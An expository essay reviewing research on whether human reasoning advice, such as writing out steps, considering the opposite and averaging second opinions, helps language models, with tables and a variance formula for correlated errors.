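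According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that a highly parallel circuit can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. If a transformer can write out as many steps as it needs, it can simulate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, so it can carry out any computation that a real computer can. In the proofs, the transformer keeps track of what is on the tape through the tokens it generates.

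A few steps may not be enough. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) considers transformers whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or about 20 steps for a million symbols. If some standard conjectures hold, these transformers can't always tell whether you can get from A to B on a map of one-way streets.

These theorems describe what a transformer could do with the right weights. They don't show that training finds those weights, or that the ordinary prose in a chain of thought works the way the tokens in the proofs do. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a deep network might still follow ten swaps without writing anything. The theory therefore supports written working mainly for long problems in which each step depends on the last.

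Networks can also do extra steps of computation without producing words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses networks that do this, for example by running the same layers repeatedly. It cites a proof that these looped networks can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Such a model would have much less reason to write out its working. The justification for writing out steps therefore depends on how developers usually build language models, just as the justification for humans depends on how memory works.

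People and models may also share a reason for working in steps. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models a new kind of word analogy and found that similarities in meaning between words interfered with the answers of both. The interference also drove people to reason step by step, but the researchers say it is unclear whether people and models benefit from doing so for similar reasons.

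### When more reasoning makes answers worse

People do worse on some tasks when they think them through in words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) tested whether chain of thought also hurts models on six such tasks.

| Task | Why thinking in words can hurt people | Effect of chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | They learn the pattern without being able to describe it | Most did worse |
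| Recognizing a face | Words describe faces poorly | All six tested did worse |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Explaining draws attention to broad rules | Learning took longer |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | They explain the conflict away | Generally did better |
| Judging how far to tilt a glass of water | Imagining the movement works better | Little difference |
| Weighing options with many features | They can't keep all the features in mind | Did better |

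In the letter task, a model saw 15 strings that fitted a pattern and had to say whether a new string did too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well either way. Liu and colleagues also report a larger drop of 36.3 percentage points, but this compares GPT-4o's immediate answers with answers from a different model, o1-preview.

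The exceptions carry over from people to models when their cause affects both. Faces, for instance, are hard for either to describe in words. In the last task, by contrast, people do badly because their memory is limited, while a model has all the options in its context. Models may do badly on the letter task because a wrong rule, once written down, stays in the context and influences the answer.

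These were models from 2024, and users had to ask most of them to reason step by step. Many newer models do so by default, so the practical question is how long they should reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for very little gain. Some discard a correct answer they have been given and start reasoning again.

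One explanation is that every step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model can solve a problem in one step that succeeds 50% of the time, in 5 steps that each succeed 97% of the time, or in 50 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. If one mistake ruins the answer, its chances of being right are 50%, 86% and 61%. Each step has to become much more reliable to make up for the greater number of steps. A better model can take bigger steps safely. This would explain the finding, cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable. The paper itself argues that the errors come from limits on the network's attention.

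Long reasoning may also be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones, but hard questions would produce this pattern even if the extra reasoning did no harm. Changing the length of the reasoning is a more informative test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) did this with questions about what other people believe or intend, and found that limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. The models also tended to start from the answer options and construct a justification for one of them. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reason before matching their conclusion to an option.

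The benefit also varies with the type of question. In *BrainBench* (2026), which tests common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant, because models reconsidered their first, overly literal reading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where models sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one.

Writing out the working is therefore sound advice for a model facing a long calculation or a chain of dependent inferences, even if the written steps don't fully explain how it reached its answer. It is poor advice for both models and people when they need to recognize a pattern that is hard to put into words.

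### Considering the opposite

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a way to reduce bias in judgment. People tend to judge a study of a controversial issue, such as the death penalty, by whether its results match their views. The researchers asked some participants to consider whether they would have judged the same study differently if its results had been the opposite. This reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite also worked better than asking for fairness in a second experiment, about how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

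A likely reason is that people don't notice what they have failed to consider. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts a number and asked them to list arguments against it before making their own estimate, which reduced the number's influence. They proposed that seeing a number brings to mind knowledge that fits it, and that looking for counterarguments brings back the knowledge that doesn't.

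A language model could benefit in a similar way. Its weights may contain a relevant fact that has little effect on an answer until something in the context brings it up. A good objection that the model writes down becomes part of the context and can change the answer. But a model asked for objections will usually produce some even if its first answer was right.

The best results so far come from a task in which models choose what evidence to collect. It is based on an experiment that Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tested it with 8, 10, 12. That triple fitted the rule, but the rule was only that the numbers had to increase. Testing a triple that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 50, would have revealed the mistake.

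In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave versions of this task to eleven models, counting three twice because they ran them with and without a chain of thought. Under one instruction, the model had to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. Under another, called Dual-Goal, it had to look for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The table shows how often the models found the rule on average.

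| Models | No special instruction | Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chain of thought (6) | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Without (5) | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The instructions clearly helped the models that reasoned before answering, but the results for the others were mixed. Reasoning alone was no substitute for the instructions. Qwen3-32B found the rule more often when Jhaveri and colleagues turned on its chain of thought (41% instead of 33%), but it proposed a smaller proportion of triples that contradicted its guess.

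These instructions don't hint at any particular rule, so the models can't have improved by guessing what answer the user wanted. They got new evidence from the tests they chose. But more contradictory tests can't explain the whole gain, because the opposites instruction raised the success rate of another model, QwQ-32B, from 50% to 59% while hardly changing the proportion of such tests.

The advice also suits this task particularly well because the hidden rules were mostly broad. When the rule is narrower than the guess, you find out that the guess is wrong by testing an example that fits it. For example, if the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and the guess is "numbers that increase", the triple 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but gets the answer no.

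A developer can also train a model to follow the advice without being prompted. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers it had given under the opposites instruction, then tested it on competition mathematics without the instruction. After each wrong answer, they told the model it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. It eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% before the training. The gain for the larger Qwen3-32B was small enough to be due to chance.

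### Evidence or a hint

It is harder to tell why an instruction to consider the opposite changes a model's answer when the model gets no new evidence. The instruction might lead the model to use a fact it had neglected, but the model might also take it as a sign that the user thinks the first answer is wrong or wants a less confident one. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in models as a tendency to amplify the assumptions in a user's prompt, such as the assumption that watermelon seeds are harmful in "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" A model with that tendency could respond to "Why might your answer be wrong?" by assuming that its answer is wrong.

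Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate each other and state their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% at the end, although it should have stayed at 50% because two opponents' chances add up to 100%. When the prompt also asked models to consider why their opponent could win, the average rose only from 67% to 70%.

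Two opponents who average 70% confidence still put their combined chances of winning at 140%, so this may not be the effect of neglected evidence. Prasad and Nguyen also found that models debating copies of themselves started at an average of exactly 50% when the prompt gave that as their chance of winning. A prompt can therefore change a model's stated confidence without giving it any argument to weigh. The researchers couldn't check which confidence levels were more accurate, because the AI judges often disagreed about who had won.

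An instruction can easily change which answer seems to be wanted. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models: A Survey and Mitigation Experiments*, Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima told GPT-3.5 that most people preferred one of two answers, and it chose that answer for 52% of pairs. When they also told it to answer as most people would, a method meant to reduce bias in human workers, the figure rose to 96%. But the model was then doing what it had been told, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a stronger bias.

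General warnings have had mixed results. Sumita and colleagues found that telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be aware of a bias reduced it. But *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o still followed "expert" opinions in the prompt even when told to ignore them. Asking the models to reason step by step or to reflect on their answers didn't solve the problem either. None of these instructions was to think of specific counterarguments, which seems to help people.

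A better test would use questions with known answers and give the instruction whether or not the first answer was right. The model should change its wrong answers much more often than its right ones if the instruction leads it to consider evidence it had neglected, but about equally often if it only takes the instruction as a hint that its answer is wrong. The test should also include a prompt of the same length for arguments in favour of the first answer, in case any additional reasoning has the same effect.

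Even an instruction that passes this test may not improve accuracy. Suppose it makes a model change half of its wrong answers and an eighth of its right ones on yes-or-no questions. A model that starts with 50 right answers out of 100 gains 25 and loses about 6. A model that starts with 80 gains 10 and loses 10, so its accuracy stays the same. The instruction could therefore become less helpful as models improve, even if it still changes the same fractions of right and wrong answers.

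For now, considering the opposite is well supported as advice for a model that can run tests or search for information. The case for using it to reconsider evidence they already have is much weaker for models than for people.

### Why second opinions help

Averaging several people's estimates usually gives a better estimate than asking one of them, because some of their errors cancel out. How much it helps depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose there are *n* judgments whose errors average zero, each error has variance *s*², and the correlation between any two errors is *r*. The variance of the average is then

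*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Squaring the sum of the errors gives *n* terms for the individual judgments, which average *s*² each, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for pairs of different judgments, which average *rs*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the formula. The table shows how much of a single judgment's variance remains.

| Number of judgments | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
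| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 51% | 90% |

Averaging ten independent judgments removes 90% of the variance of a single judgment, but if the judgments have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten removes only 45%. The remaining fraction of the variance can't fall below the correlation, however many judgments are added, so at 0.5 even a million judgments are no better than two independent ones.

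The formula applies equally to people, models and thermometers because it doesn't depend on what produces the judgments. It does assume that the judgments are all equally accurate. If one adviser's errors have a variance of 1, another's have a variance of 9, and the errors are independent, a simple average of the two judgments has an error variance of 2.5. It would then be better to listen only to the first adviser, or to give the second much less weight.

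### Asking the same model again

A user can get ten answers from one model by asking the same question in ten new conversations. The answers may differ because of sampling, but they all come from the same weights. Suppose a model estimates the distances between many pairs of cities. For each pair, its average answer is wrong by some amount, and individual answers vary around that average. If the errors in the averages have a variance of 900 across pairs, and the variation around each average has a variance of 100, the correlation between two answers' errors is 900/1,000, or 0.9. Averaging ten answers reduces the random variance from 100 to 10, so 91% of the total variance remains.

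Taking a majority vote of a model's answers has the same limitation. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 answers is nearly always right, as with independent sources. But if the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Repeated sampling shows which answer the model gives most often, and treating each repetition as new support for that answer would be double counting.

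Sampling several answers is therefore most useful when a model makes random slips, as it might in a long calculation. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, but it adds random error without removing the error they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that the code a model wrote was less varied than the code it had learned from. Changing the temperature or the prompt didn't solve this, and the problem was worse in models trained on human feedback.

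Varying a question in ways that shouldn't affect the answer can work better than repeating it unchanged. If a model favours whichever option comes first, asking again in the same order will reproduce the error. If the options are shuffled each time, different options come first, so the bias tends to cancel out. Averaging over several wordings can also cancel out errors that depend on the wording.

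People can also get a second opinion from themselves. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have, and a delayed one helped about a third as much.

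A delay between guesses probably helps people because they forget their first guess and think of different facts the second time. A model can make its second guess in a new conversation instead of waiting. How much the second guess helps depends on how much of the model's error is random.

### Asking other models and other people

Asking a different model seems more promising, but different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to over 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

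Some of this agreement might occur even if the models were independent. A question may have one tempting wrong option that people answering separately would also tend to choose. The official answer may also be wrong, so that two models that both give the right answer seem to share an error. Mistakes in the answer key would make accurate models look especially similar, because those models make fewer real errors.

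The 60% figure isn't the correlation *r* in the formula, but another experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring it. They had 20 models rate how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, then calculated how strongly the models' differences from human ratings were correlated. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. At that level, averaging ten models would leave about 69% of the variance. But this may exaggerate how much the models' errors have in common, because if the human rating of a résumé is too low, every model that rates it correctly will appear to have made the same error.

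Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A user who asks a second chatbot to check the first has the same problem. If the chatbots disagree, at least one is wrong, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

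The same caution applies to people. Ten doctors who learned from the same faulty guideline may all recommend the wrong dose. People who consult the same chatbot can also make the same mistakes, so a colleague who confirms a chatbot's answer may just be repeating it.

The norm "give less weight to opinions that share a source" therefore applies to judgments from people and models for the same reason. It is often easier to follow with people, who can sometimes say where they heard something. A model usually can't identify the training text behind its answer, and a model from another company may have been trained on the same text. For a sum, a calculator is a better second opinion than another chatbot, because it is unlikely to make the same mistake.
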